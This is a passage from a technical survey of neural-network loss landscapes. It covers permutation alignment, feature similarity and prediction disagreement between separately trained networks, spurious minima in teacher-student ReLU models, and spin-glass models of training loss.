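When a barrier remains after alignment, the networks may be in different basins or the search may have missed the right permutation. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that the conjecture is essentially impossible to disprove for any realistically wide network because there are so many permutations. A failed search is still evidence that the basins differ, and that evidence is stronger if the same search reliably finds the right permutation in cases where it is known.

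Simulated annealing fails this check. On VGG and ResNet networks, it could not lower the barrier even between shuffled copies of a single network, so its failure on separate runs is not evidence about whether they reached the same minimum. In a handful of tests, weight matching did recover a known random permutation exactly, within three or four passes over the layers. Exact copies are the easy case, because the right permutation gives a perfect match in every layer. But the straight-through estimator, which directly lowers the loss at the midpoint, improved on weight matching only a little, which also suggests that poor search is not the whole explanation.

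Without REPAIR's correction to the variance of the averaged channels, the barrier between ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 was 16 points, even with a method that could match each filter to a weighted mixture of others. With REPAIR and ordinary activation matching, it was about 1.5 points. Most of the barrier had therefore come from the loss of variance, rather than from a poor permutation or a different basin.

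The correlation of 0.4 between matched channels is more informative than the barriers. Activation matching solves each layer exactly, so no other permutation could raise the total correlation. If two runs had reached reordered copies of the same minimum, every correlation would be 1, so the networks that Jordan and colleagues examined were not copies of each other, even approximately. Alignment can show only that two different solutions have enough in common for their average to work, even when they come from different data. Jordan and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of CIFAR-100, each with mostly different classes, and a corrected mixture of the two had a lower test loss on the full set of classes than either network.

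There are also minima that no permutation connects. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two networks by hand, each with two hidden layers of two units, that classify points in a square by whether $x_1<0$ and $x_2>0$. One checks $x_2$ in its first layer and $x_1$ in its second, and the other does the reverse. The networks are equivalent on all the data, since both output $-\max(0,x_1)-\max(0,-x_2)$ everywhere in the square. There are only four ways to reorder the units, and all four leave a barrier. The example does not contradict the conjecture, since SGD did not produce these networks. But it shows that equivalent networks can differ in which layer computes a feature, as well as in the order of features within a layer, and no method that matches filters layer by layer can correct for the first difference.

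Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that in narrow networks, two runs are often related by a linear map that is not a permutation, so that one filter in A corresponds to a mixture of several filters in B. This would explain why width helps, since a wider layer is more likely to contain a close match for each filter. It would also mean that at ordinary width, even the best permutation may leave a barrier.

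## How separately trained networks differ in features and predictions

Activation matching gave a typical correlation of about 0.4 between the paired channels of two networks. This is consistent with some filters recurring almost exactly and others having no counterpart. The correlation also doesn't measure how often the two networks make different predictions.

### Which filters recur

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) examined the pairs individually in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four AlexNet-style networks on ImageNet from different random weights, and all four had an accuracy between 58.65% and 58.84%. They then correlated the channels of each layer between two of the networks, over all validation images and positions. The table gives the share of filters in one network that had no correlation above 0.5 with any filter in the other.

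| Convolutional layer | Filters | No partner above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

In the first layer, where most filters detect edges or patches of colour, correlations ranged from about 0.3 for the worst pairs to nearly 1 for the best. Matching by mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, gave much the same pairs.

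A filter with no match in another network may still belong to a group of filters that appears in both networks. In the second layer, for example, one network had four filters for green objects and the other had three, so one-to-one matching leaves one unmatched. Li and colleagues tested for these shared subspaces by predicting each channel in one network from a weighted sum of the other network's channels, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 channels predicted almost as well as all 256, with an error of 0.39 against 0.37. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 channels gave an error of about 0.24, against 0.17 for all 96.

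The baseline for these errors is about 0.5, the error under the heaviest penalty, which left almost nothing to predict from. The first layer's channels are therefore largely predictable from the other network's, but the second layer's are only modestly so. In layers 3 to 5, the error was 0.43 to 0.48 even without a penalty. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the features there were unique to each network or the fit was poor. A moderate penalty lowered the error in all three layers, which suggests that poor fit was at least partly responsible.

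*Convergent Learning* concludes that separately trained networks share subspaces but not the particular filters that span them. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes a similar pattern in sparse autoencoders, which are not convolutional classifiers.

### Filters as draws from a shared distribution

Two layers can also be alike as populations, even if no filter in one has a twin in the other. Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, build a model on this idea. Suppose a layer has $n$ filters $w_i$, drawn independently from some distribution, and an activation function $\sigma$. The similarity of its responses to two inputs $x$ and $x'$ is

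$$k(x,x') = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(w_i\cdot x)\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x').$$

For large $n$, this average is close to a value that depends on the distribution but not on the particular draw. A second network with fresh draws from the same distribution therefore has nearly the same $k$ for every pair of inputs. Two sets of vectors with the same dot products differ only by a rotation, possibly with a reflection, so a rotation $A$ approximately turns one network's responses into the other's.

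The next layer's weights have to rotate along with their inputs. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of those weights in a common set of coordinates, then an individual network has the covariance $\hat C = A^\top C A$. The rainbow model assumes that layers depend on each other only through such rotations, and that the filters within a layer are otherwise independent. In its Gaussian version, the covariance determines everything else, and a layer's weights are

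$$W = G\,\hat C^{1/2},$$

where the entries of $G$ are independent standard normal numbers. In a convolutional layer, each row of $W$ is one filter, and the rotation mixes the input channels in the same way at every position.

The rotation here relates the responses of two networks with different filters, and only approximately, so it does not contradict the proof that ReLU rules out rotations as symmetries.

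Guth and colleagues tested the model on ResNets and on scattering networks, in which the spatial filters are fixed wavelets and training determines only how to combine channels. They compared networks of increasing width with a wide reference network. After alignment, the responses moved closer to the reference as width increased, in every layer of a scattering network trained on CIFAR-10 and in most layers of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. In the ResNet's last few layers, the remaining error was about as large as the responses. In a smaller scattering network, the weight covariances also converged, and about 30 of 128 directions accounted for most of the accuracy.

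Guth and colleagues also generated new networks from the model. They estimated the covariances of a trained scattering network with seven hidden layers, then drew new Gaussian weights one layer at a time, aligning each layer before drawing the next. The new network classified 85% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, or 89% after they retrained its final classifier, compared with 92% for the original. Since none of the original filters remained, the covariances must carry most of what the network had learned. The accuracy is less impressive given that one method they cite reaches 90% with untrained convolutional kernels, although most such methods stay below 83%.

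The Gaussian model depends on the fixed wavelets, because ordinary convolutional networks learn spatial filters that respond to particular orientations and frequencies, and a single Gaussian distribution cannot reproduce those filters. Even with the wavelets, the model was inadequate on ImageNet at practical widths. Guth and colleagues also did not test whether the filters are independent beyond the Gaussian case. For ordinary image classifiers, there is good evidence that many layers have similar responses up to a rotation, but not that their filters are interchangeable random draws.

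In the scattering networks on CIFAR-10, training mostly stretched the whole population of filters along a few directions. The filters' relative positions barely changed, so undoing the stretch nearly recovered the initial weights. The population learned the task without individual filters specialising as they do in the teacher-student models.

### What equal loss implies

Comparing two networks' predictions requires no alignment, because exact copies make the same prediction for every image. The networks' disagreement is the fraction of images to which they assign different classes.

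Equal training loss limits how often two networks can disagree only if the loss is low, and only on the training images. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the loss on an image is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the network's probability for the right class. A misclassified image has $p\le\tfrac12$, so its loss is at least $\ln 2\approx0.69$. If each network has a mean loss of 0.002, each misclassifies at most 0.3% of the training images, so the two can disagree on at most 0.6% of them.

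Equal test accuracy is a weak constraint as well. Suppose two networks, A and B, each classify 9,500 of 10,000 test images correctly. Some of the possibilities are:

| Overlap of errors | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 9,500 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Partial | 9,260 | 240 | 240 | 260 | 500 |
| Chance level | 9,025 | 475 | 475 | 25 | about 972 |
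| None | 9,000 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |

In the first row, we assume that the networks also make the same wrong guesses. In the second, we assume that they guess differently on 20 of the 260 images that both get wrong, and in the third, that wrong guesses are random among the nine incorrect classes.

### Disagreement between runs and within a run

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, measured disagreement between the predictions of small convolutional networks and of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Networks saved at different points in one run made similar predictions, but the final networks trained from different initial weights disagreed much more. The weight vectors of separate runs were also nearly orthogonal, but this is weak evidence that the networks compute different functions, since randomly reordering the filters of a single network would usually also produce a nearly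 orthogonal weight vector.

They also sampled networks around a single solution, for instance by moving in random directions or switching off random units. Some of these samples were far from the solution in weight space but made similar predictions. On photographs of house numbers, which are unlike anything in CIFAR-10, the average divergence between predicted probabilities was 0.384 for separate runs and 0.153 within one run.

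Separate runs still share many of their errors. For two networks with accuracies $a$ and $a^*$ on $C$ classes, Fort and colleagues calculate that errors with only chance overlap would give a disagreement of

$$a(1-a^*) + a^*(1-a) + (1-a)(1-a^*)\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}.$$

At the ResNet-20's accuracy of 90%, this is 18.9%, and the measured disagreement was lower.

A deep ensemble makes use of these differences by averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks, and it is usually more accurate than any one of them. Networks can disagree even when a low-loss path joins them, so high-loss barriers are not essential to explaining this gain. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still follows Fort and colleagues in attributing it to distinct solutions separated by such barriers. Separate low-loss regions do add some variety, since Yunis finds that networks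 from different regions agree less on training images than networks from the same region.

### Equal accuracy on average, different errors

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with the same settings. After 64 epochs, the average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart. Almost all of this spread came from chance in which test images each run classified correctly. When Jordan split the test set in half, the runs that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

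The spread is close to what one would expect if each run's errors on different images were independent. If a fraction $\varepsilon_i$ of runs misclassify image $i$, independence predicts a variance in accuracy of

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

This gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. From the small excess, Jordan estimates that accuracy on the whole distribution of such images varies by only about 0.033 points between runs.

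For one pair of test images, whether a run classified the first correctly was nearly independent of whether it classified the second correctly. Runs classified the first correctly 36.2% of the time and the second 60.7% of the time, so independence predicts that 21.97% of runs get both right, and 21.83% did. Across runs, two networks' errors still overlap more than chance would predict, because the same images are difficult in most runs. However, there is a 46% chance that exactly one of two randomly chosen runs classifies the first image correctly.

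If training runs are calibrated, the expected disagreement between two of them equals their error rate. Suppose there are two classes, and a fraction $q$ of runs assign an image to the first. Two runs then disagree on the image with probability $2q(1-q)$. Calibration means that a fraction $q$ of such images belong to the first class, so the probability that a run is wrong is also $q(1-q)+(1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$. Jordan proves the same result for any number of classes. The second row of the table above is an example, with 500 errors per network and 500 disagreements.

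Separately trained networks that are equally accurate on familiar images can differ more on unfamiliar ones. Across 1,000 ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, Jordan estimates a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.034 percentage points on images like the training set, but 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects.

### How much the initial weights matter

Jordan also changed a single initial weight by a tenth of a percent and kept everything else the same. After 128 epochs, the changed and unchanged networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different random seeds. This replicates a result from Summers and Dinneen's *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021). In practice, then, networks that start with almost identical filters in the same order still learn different functions.

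In long training runs, varying just one of the initial weights, the order of the images or their random distortions produced about as much variance in accuracy as varying all three. Fort and colleagues had found that the initial weights mattered more than the order of the data. The learning rate may explain part of the difference between these results, since in their experiments the order mattered more at higher learning rates.

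Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, asked whether the overall scale of the initial weights affects the trained network. They trained ResNet-9s on CIFAR-10 with scales from 0.1 to 2.5. With SGD at a low learning rate and a batch size of 128, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although training accuracy was above 99.5% at every scale. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 barely changed this. The spread in test accuracy was 4.3 points with Adam and 0.0 points with a standard SGD recipe that combines a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation.

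The toy model $y=w_1w_2x$ shows how the scale can persist. Under gradient flow, $w_1^2-w_2^2$ never changes. A run from (2, 0.1) ends near (2.06, 0.49), while one from (0.5, 0.1) ends near (1.06, 0.94). Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ shrinks the difference of squares by a factor of $e^{-2\lambda t}$, so how much of it remains depends on the accumulated weight decay, roughly $\lambda$ times the sum of the learning rates over all steps. In the ResNet-9 experiments, a total of about 0.94 left a spread of 17.4 points, and about 4.7 reduced it to less than 1 point. Both end points in the toy model compute the same function, whereas in the ResNets the initial scale also affected test accuracy.

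Runs can learn different functions even when the spread is zero. Das and colleagues compared average accuracies at different scales, not the predictions of individual networks. Their standard recipe can remove the effect of scale and still produce networks that disagree on particular images, as Jordan's networks did.

Networks with different training histories can also remain different after a shared final phase of training. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), 20 pairs of such networks went through 10,000 updates of common training. Sixteen pairs reached matching accuracy during this phase, but at that point they still disagreed on an average of 3.06% of predictions. At the end of the phase, disagreement averaged 2.74% across all 20 pairs, almost twice their error rate, and their internal responses still differed clearly. Longer common training might have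 reduced these differences further.

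## Minima that are worse than the best one

Separately trained networks can make different predictions for particular images and still have equally low loss. But training can also end at a spurious minimum, a local minimum whose loss is higher than the lowest attainable. Spurious minima exist even in tiny convolutional networks, though training seems to get stuck in them mainly when the network has barely enough filters for its task.

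### One filter facing the wrong way

Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Learns One-hidden-layer CNN*, found a spurious minimum in a network with a single filter $w$. The filter reads $k$ patches $Z_1,\dots,Z_k$ of the input, which do not overlap, and a trainable output layer gives each patch its own weight:

$$f(Z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i \max(0,\,w\cdot Z_i).$$

A teacher of the same form, with filter $w^*$ and output weights $a^*$, supplies the right answers for Gaussian inputs. Both filters have length 1, so only the angle $\phi$ between them matters. The expected loss is

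$$\ell = \frac{1}{4\pi}\Big[(\pi-1)\big(\|a\|^2+\|a^*\|^2\big) - 2\,(g(\phi)-1)\,a\cdot a^* + \Big(\sum_i a_i-\sum_i a^*_i\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $g(\phi) = (\pi-\phi)\cos\phi+\sin\phi$ falls from $\pi$ when the filters coincide to 0 when they are opposite.

The angle appears only in the middle term. Gradient descent turns the filter towards the teacher's if $a\cdot a^*$ is positive and away from it if $a\cdot a^*$ is negative. Training can therefore end at the global minimum, where $\phi=0$ and $a=a^*$, or at a spurious one, where the filter points in exactly the opposite direction and the output weights are the best possible for that filter. If the teacher's output weights sum to zero, for example, the student converges to $a = -a^*/(\pi-1)$, with a loss 78% as high as if it always output zero. The loss is lower than with zero output because $-\max(0,-z)$ increases with $z$, as $\max(0,z)$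 does, and so approximates it, though poorly.

Du and colleagues prove that training can reach either the global or the spurious minimum with a probability that does not shrink as the network grows. Flipping the sign of the filter, the output weights, or both turns one random start into three others. At least one of these four starts leads to the global minimum if the steps are small enough. If the teacher's output weights nearly cancel, then with high probability one of the four leads to the spurious minimum. The table gives the share of 5,000 random starts that reached the global minimum for different values of the ratio $\rho = (\sum_i a^*_i)^2/\|a^*\|^2$.

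| Patches | $\rho=0$ | $\rho=1$ | $\rho=4$ | $\rho=9$ | $\rho=16$ | $\rho=25$ | Spurious minimum exists for $\rho$ below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8.6 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 1 | 21.1 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 32.5 |

The last column follows from the loss formula. The opposite-facing filter is stable only while $a\cdot a^*$ is negative, which becomes $\rho < (k+\pi-1)/\pi$ when the output weights are the best ones for that filter. The success rates fit this condition well, reaching 1 once $\rho$ is above the threshold. A teacher that gives every patch the same weight has $\rho=k$, so this spurious minimum does not exist with two or more patches.

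When $\rho=0$, the output weights start at zero, and the first step makes them proportional to $(g(\phi)-1)\,a^*$. They then have the right sign exactly when the filter starts within 90 degrees of the teacher's, which is true of half of all random filters and explains the even odds.

Filter order cannot explain the worse minima when there is only one filter. A few restarts would solve the problem in this case, but they are less effective in layers with many units.

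### Students that are only just large enough

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied a student with $n$ hidden units and a teacher with $k$. All output weights are fixed at 1, the inputs are Gaussian, and the teacher's vectors $v_j$ are perpendicular and of length 1. The loss is

$$F(w_1,\dots,w_n) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,w_i\cdot x)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max(0,v_j\cdot x)\Big)^2.$$

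The layers are fully connected, the special case of convolution where each kernel covers the whole input. When $n=k$, the global minima correspond to the $k!$ ways to match student units to teacher vectors.

Safran and Shamir prove that spurious minima exist for every $n=k$ from 6 to 20. They ran gradient descent until it almost stopped at a point $w$ with a loss well above zero, then used exact arithmetic to bound three quantities there: the length of the gradient (at most $\epsilon$), the smallest Hessian eigenvalue (at least $\lambda$) and the third derivatives nearby (at most $B$). For any unit direction $u$,

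$$F(w+tu) - F(w) \;\ge\; -\epsilon t + \tfrac12\lambda t^2 - \tfrac16 Bt^3.$$

If the right-hand side is positive at some small distance $t$, the loss is higher everywhere on the sphere of radius $t$ than at its centre, so a local minimum lies inside the sphere. For $k=6$, the minimum lies within about $10^{-7}$ of the point where gradient descent stopped.

They also counted how often gradient descent ended at a spurious minimum, in 1,000 runs for each pair of sizes:

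| Teacher units | Student of equal size | One extra unit | Two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found | none found |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | none found |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none found |

The failure rate reached 94% when the teacher and student both had 20 units, and 49.1% when the teacher had 19 and the student had 20. Students with two or more extra units never failed, but no student had more than 20 units, and the trend with one extra unit suggests that larger problems might need more than two extra units.

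The loss at these minima is fairly low, averaging 0.025 for $k=6$ and 0.033 for $k=20$, or about 2.5% and 1% of the loss of the best constant output. Nearly all random teachers of these sizes also produce spurious minima, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

### Spurious minima keep much of the target's symmetry

At the spurious minimum for $k=6$, five numbers describe all 36 of the student's weights. Five of the student's units have a component of 0.99 along their own teacher vector, 0.31 along the sixth teacher vector and −0.05 along each of the other four. The sixth unit has a component of −0.60 along its own teacher vector and 0.22 along each of the other five. It points away from the vector it should match, and the other units' components along that vector partly compensate.

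Arjevani and Field (2019), in *On the Principle of Least Symmetry Breaking in Shallow ReLU Models*, explain the pattern in terms of symmetry. Suppose the teacher's vectors are the coordinate axes, with $d$ inputs and $d$ student units. Reordering the inputs or the student's units then leaves the loss unchanged. The global solution $w_i=v_i$ stays the same under any reordering applied to the units and inputs together, and there are $6!=720$ of these for $d=6$. The spurious minimum stays the same under the $5!=120$ that leave the odd unit in place. It loses as little of the global solution's symmetry as possible, in the sense that no other group of reorderings lies between the group of 120 and the group of 720.

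This makes the minima much easier to find. As with identical filters, the gradient has the same symmetry as the weights, so it follows the same five-number pattern. Setting it to zero gives five equations in five unknowns, whatever $d$ is. There are only two unknowns if all the units play the same role, and six if two or more units differ from the rest.

Arjevani and Field (2021), in *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, solve these equations as series in powers of $1/\sqrt d$. With one unit facing the wrong way, the loss is approximately

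$$\Big(\frac12-\frac{2}{\pi^2}\Big)\frac1d \approx \frac{0.297}{d},$$

and two or three such units double or triple it. Because the equations make sense even when $d$ is not a whole number, one can calculate where the critical point with one wrong unit changes from a saddle to a minimum. This happens at $d\approx5.71$, which agrees with the first failures at six units.

Spurious minima also have copies under reorderings of units and inputs. The one with a single wrong unit has $d\cdot d!$ copies, while the global minimum has $d!$. For $d=20$, that is 20 times as many as the global minimum, and the minimum with three wrong units has 1,140 times as many. The growing number of copies may partly explain why larger students fail more often, but it does not determine how likely training is to reach a spurious minimum.

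Other spurious minima seem to have little effect on training. In these, most or all units are nearly opposite to their teacher vectors, and the loss approaches $\tfrac12-\tfrac1\pi\approx0.18$ as $d$ grows. Since $\max(0,-z)=\max(0,z)-z$, reversing every unit changes the output only by a linear term, and a small component shared by all the units restores most of it. Arjevani (2023), in *Hidden Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, calls these minima hidden because gradient descent from a standard random initialisation has never found one. The initial loss is much higher than the loss at these minima, so training doesn't avoid them by starting below them. Their curvature is also the same, to leading order, as at the minima that training does find. Arjevani shows that the lowest-loss paths away from the two kinds of minima differ in symmetry, but this doesn't yet explain why training avoids the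 hidden ones.

### Extra units open a way down

Arjevani and Field (2022) prove in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* that, for large $d$, extra units turn some of these minima into saddles. The proof concerns new isolated critical points of the same type that appear in the wider network. The old critical points also remain there as flat sets, in line with what Huang and Deng call the embedding principle.

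If all the units are reversed, adding one unit turns the minimum into a saddle with $d-1$ independent directions of descent. If one unit differs from the others, spurious minima of this type still exist from $d=8$ after one unit is added. This is the size at which Safran and Shamir first saw a student with one extra unit fail. Adding a second unit turns these minima into saddles with at least $d-2$ directions of descent.

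Adding units hardly changes the loss at these points, but it lowers the curvature along directions that make the still interchangeable units different from one another. For large $d$, the smallest eigenvalue in those directions is about 0.091 with no extra units, 0.023 with one and at most −0.12 with two. The curvature remains positive along directions that keep the units interchangeable, so descending from the former minimum requires breaking its remaining symmetry.

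Minima with less symmetry may remain with two extra units, although Safran and Shamir found none in their runs. For a given size, the result also holds if the teacher's vectors are not quite perpendicular. In experiments in 2019, Arjevani and Field found similarly symmetric critical points with other activation functions, with a few layers, and with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, but not with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 2.

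### Finding symmetry without finding the minimum

All these calculations depend on knowing the form of the critical point. Liu (2026), in *A General Topological Symmetry Index for Critical Orbits*, avoids this requirement by building on the fact from calculus that if a function slopes down at one end of an interval and up at the other, its slope must be zero somewhere in between. Liu's index extends this fact to a region of weight space with no critical points on its boundary. A nonzero entry in the index proves that the region contains a critical point with at least a certain symmetry. Liu's examples include a small teacher-student network and a transformer.

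However, the index does not distinguish minima from some saddles. An isolated critical point contributes +1 if its Hessian has an even number of negative eigenvalues and −1 if it has an odd number, so a minimum counts the same as a saddle with two negative eigenvalues. The method also requires a compact symmetry group, which excludes ReLU's rescaling symmetry.

Looking for patterns in the weights may miss some of the symmetry. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, trained a three-layer ReLU network to reproduce the function $\sum_i\max(0,x_i)$. Every reordering or rescaling except the trivial one changed the trained weights, yet the Hessian had repeated eigenvalues. Arjevani traces these to symmetries of the network's derivative.

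### A layer wider than the training set

Nguyen and Hein (2018), in *Optimization Landscape and Expressivity of Deep CNNs*, prove a much more favourable result for deep convolutional networks in which one hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples. A neuron here is one filter at one position, so the condition for layer $k$ is

$$n_k = T_k\,P_{k-1} \ge N,$$

where $T_k$ is the number of filters, $P_{k-1}$ is the number of positions and $N$ is the number of examples. A layer on MNIST with 26 × 26 positions needs 89 filters for the 60,000 training images. Parameter sharing keeps such a layer small, since with 3 by 3 kernels on a single input channel it has only 801 filter weights.

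Width helps because it can make the layer's responses to different examples linearly independent. Let $F$ be the matrix with one row of responses per example, and suppose that a single output layer $U$ follows, with targets $Y$. Ignoring biases, the squared loss has zero gradient with respect to $U$ when

$$F^\top(FU-Y)=0.$$

If the $N$ rows of $F$ are linearly independent, $F^\top$ maps only the zero vector to zero, so $FU=Y$ and the network fits every example exactly. Nguyen and Hein extend this result to networks with more layers after the wide one. They require that these later layers do not get wider towards the output, that their activation functions are smooth and strictly increasing or decreasing, and that the layer right after the wide one is fully connected. Every critical point where $F$ and the later weight matrices have full rank is then a global minimum with zero training error.

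If the next layer is convolutional, each shared weight's gradient is a sum over positions. This sum can be zero even if its terms are not, and whether the theorem extends to this case is an open question. VGG's first layer meets the width condition on ImageNet, with about 3 million neurons for 1.2 million images, but its next layer is also convolutional. The theorem on critical points does not cover VGG's ReLU activations, max pooling, or usual cross-entropy loss.

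The full-rank condition may also fail to exclude bad critical points, even though the weights that violate it have zero volume in weight space when the activation functions are suitably smooth. Isolated critical points have zero volume too, so the bad ones could all violate the condition. Nguyen and Hein argue that this is unlikely, because a small change to the weights restores full rank and should then allow the loss to decrease, but they leave this as a conjecture.

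The theorem also does not show that gradient descent reaches a global minimum, or how long it would take. The lower bound on the gradient contains the smallest singular value of $F$, which was $2\times10^{-8}$ in Nguyen and Hein's trained MNIST network with 89 filters. The bound therefore allows the gradient to be almost zero while the loss is still high. The width condition was stricter than necessary in practice, since 30 filters were enough for zero training error.

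### Which setting is closest to practice

The results do not contradict each other, because they concern different loss surfaces.

| | Du and colleagues | Safran and Shamir | Nguyen and Hein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | one filter, as in the teacher | equal to the teacher or slightly larger | one layer with at least as many neurons as examples |
| Data | all Gaussian inputs | all Gaussian inputs | a finite training set |
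| Target | a teacher of the same form | a teacher with perpendicular vectors | any class labels |
| Spurious minima | one kind, if the teacher's output weights nearly cancel | proved for 6 to 20 units | none among full-rank critical points |

When the loss is averaged over all Gaussian inputs, $N$ is effectively infinite, so no layer can meet Nguyen and Hein's condition. The wide-layer setting is closer to practice in both data and target, because image classifiers train on finite datasets whose labels do not come from a small network of known size. Practical networks only roughly match its assumption about width. Nguyen and Hein put the widest layer of a ResNet at about 800,000 neurons, which is fewer than the number of ImageNet images, and random distortions of the training images make the effective dataset even larger.

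Training runs of real networks suggest that bad minima seldom matter when the network can fit its data. A run that ends with a training loss close to zero has not stopped at a minimum much worse than the best, whatever the rest of the surface looks like. Jordan's 60,000 runs on CIFAR-10 also differed by at most a few percentage points in test accuracy and showed no sign of a large group of failures like those in Safran and Shamir's experiments.

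This check doesn't work for networks that cannot fit their data, including many trained on ImageNet. Similar losses across runs could mean that all the runs come close to the lowest possible loss, or that they all get stuck at about the same higher loss. The best-known argument for the first possibility comes from spin-glass models, in which minima far above the lowest loss are rare.

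## Spin-glass models of the loss surface

A spin glass is a magnetic material in which some pairs of atoms tend to align and others tend to point in opposite directions, in no regular pattern. Zecchina and Perrupato (2026), in *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions*, describe two features of these systems. The interactions are random but stay fixed while the atoms' spins change, which physicists call quenched disorder. The interactions also conflict, which physicists call frustration. If atoms 1 and 2 tend to align, and so do 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 tend to point in opposite directions, every arrangement goes against at least one of these tendencies. A large system of this kind can settle into any of a huge number of arrangements, each a local minimum of the energy.

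In the analogy with training, the weights correspond to the spins, the data to the fixed interactions, and the loss to the energy. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015) showed that, under strong assumptions, the loss of a fully connected ReLU network becomes the energy of a spherical spin glass, whose critical points mathematicians had already counted. Nearly all the minima in that model have close to the lowest possible energy. Whether the same is true of an image classifier depends on how much of the network's structure the derivation preserves.

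### A network as a sum over paths

Take a ReLU network with $H$ layers of weights, no biases and a single output. Each ReLU unit either passes on its input unchanged or outputs zero, so the network's output is a sum over all paths from the inputs to the output:

$$y = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} x_i\,A_{ij}\prod_{k=1}^{H} w_{ij}^{(k)}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th input, $j$ numbers the paths that start there, and $w_{ij}^{(1)},\dots,w_{ij}^{(H)}$ are the weights along the path. The factor $A_{ij}$ is 1 if every unit on the path is active and 0 otherwise. With one input $x$ and two hidden units, whose incoming weights are $a_1, a_2$ and outgoing weights $b_1, b_2$, this is

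$$y = x A_1 a_1 b_1 + x A_2 a_2 b_2.$$

The formula is exact and also holds for convolutional networks. As long as the same units stay active, the output is a polynomial of degree $H$ in the weights.

In a convolutional network, many paths use the same weights. Suppose a 28 by 28 image passes through two layers of 16 filters, each 3 by 3, without padding, and the output sums each final channel, multiplies each sum by its own weight, and adds the results. This network has 2,464 weights and about 12 million paths. Multiplying the weights along each path gives only 20,736 different products of three weights, and each product occurs at 576 positions.

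### From paths to a spin glass

Choromanska and colleagues assume that each $A_{ij}$ is 1 with the same probability $\rho$, independent of the inputs, and then average over the $A_{ij}$, which replaces each one with the constant $\rho$. In a real network, the inputs and weights determine which paths are active. For example, the first hidden unit above is active exactly when $a_1x>0$, and a convolutional filter is active where the image contains something like its pattern. Averaging also removes the nonlinearity, leaving $\rho$ times the output of a network without activation functions.

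The model treats the inputs as standard normal random numbers, with an independent copy $X_{ij}$ for every path. In a real network, all the paths that start at one pixel carry the same value. Convolution adds further dependence. If every path in the example is active, the coefficient of each product of weights is a sum of pixel values, and there are only 25 different sums, one for each offset in the 5 by 5 window that the two kernels cover together. The model would replace these sums with 20,736 independent random numbers. Most of the ruggedness of the final surface comes from this treatment of the inputs.

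The model then reduces the number of distinct weights to $\Lambda = \Psi^{1/H}$, where $\Psi$ is the number of paths, and assumes that the restricted network makes almost the same predictions as the original. For 100 inputs, 25 hidden units and one output, $\Psi = 2{,}500$ and $\Lambda = 50$, so 50 values replace 2,525 weights. To support this assumption, Choromanska and colleagues cite work in which a small set of weights was enough to predict up to 95% of a network's parameters. They also restricted a network's weights to three possible values and lost less than 2.5% in accuracy on a subset of MNIST. Convolutional networks arguably fit the assumption better than fully connected ones, because they already reuse a few weights many times. However, the theorem behind this step only bounds the correlation between the two networks' predictions, which does not guarantee that their loss surfaces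 have the same number of minima, since even functions that are close everywhere can differ in that number.

The distinct weights must also be spread over the connections so that every ordered product of $H$ of them occurs equally often. Real networks are far from this, because each path takes exactly one weight from each layer, and consecutive connections on the path must share a unit. The convolutional example uses only 20,736 of about $1.5\times10^{10}$ ordered triples of its weights. Weight sharing does not help, because a first-layer kernel weight recurs at every position in that layer but never appears in the second.

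The last condition on the weights fixes their sum of squares, which puts them on a sphere. Weight decay penalises this sum but does not fix it. Batch normalisation makes the output independent of each filter's length, so each filter in effect has its own sphere.

The loss function needs an assumption too. For the absolute error, Choromanska and colleagues set the targets at the largest magnitude that the output can reach, so the error never changes sign. For the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-y_ty)$ with target $y_t$, they treat the choice between the two arguments as another coin toss that is independent of the output, although the output determines it. Both losses then become linear in the output. Up to constants, the result is

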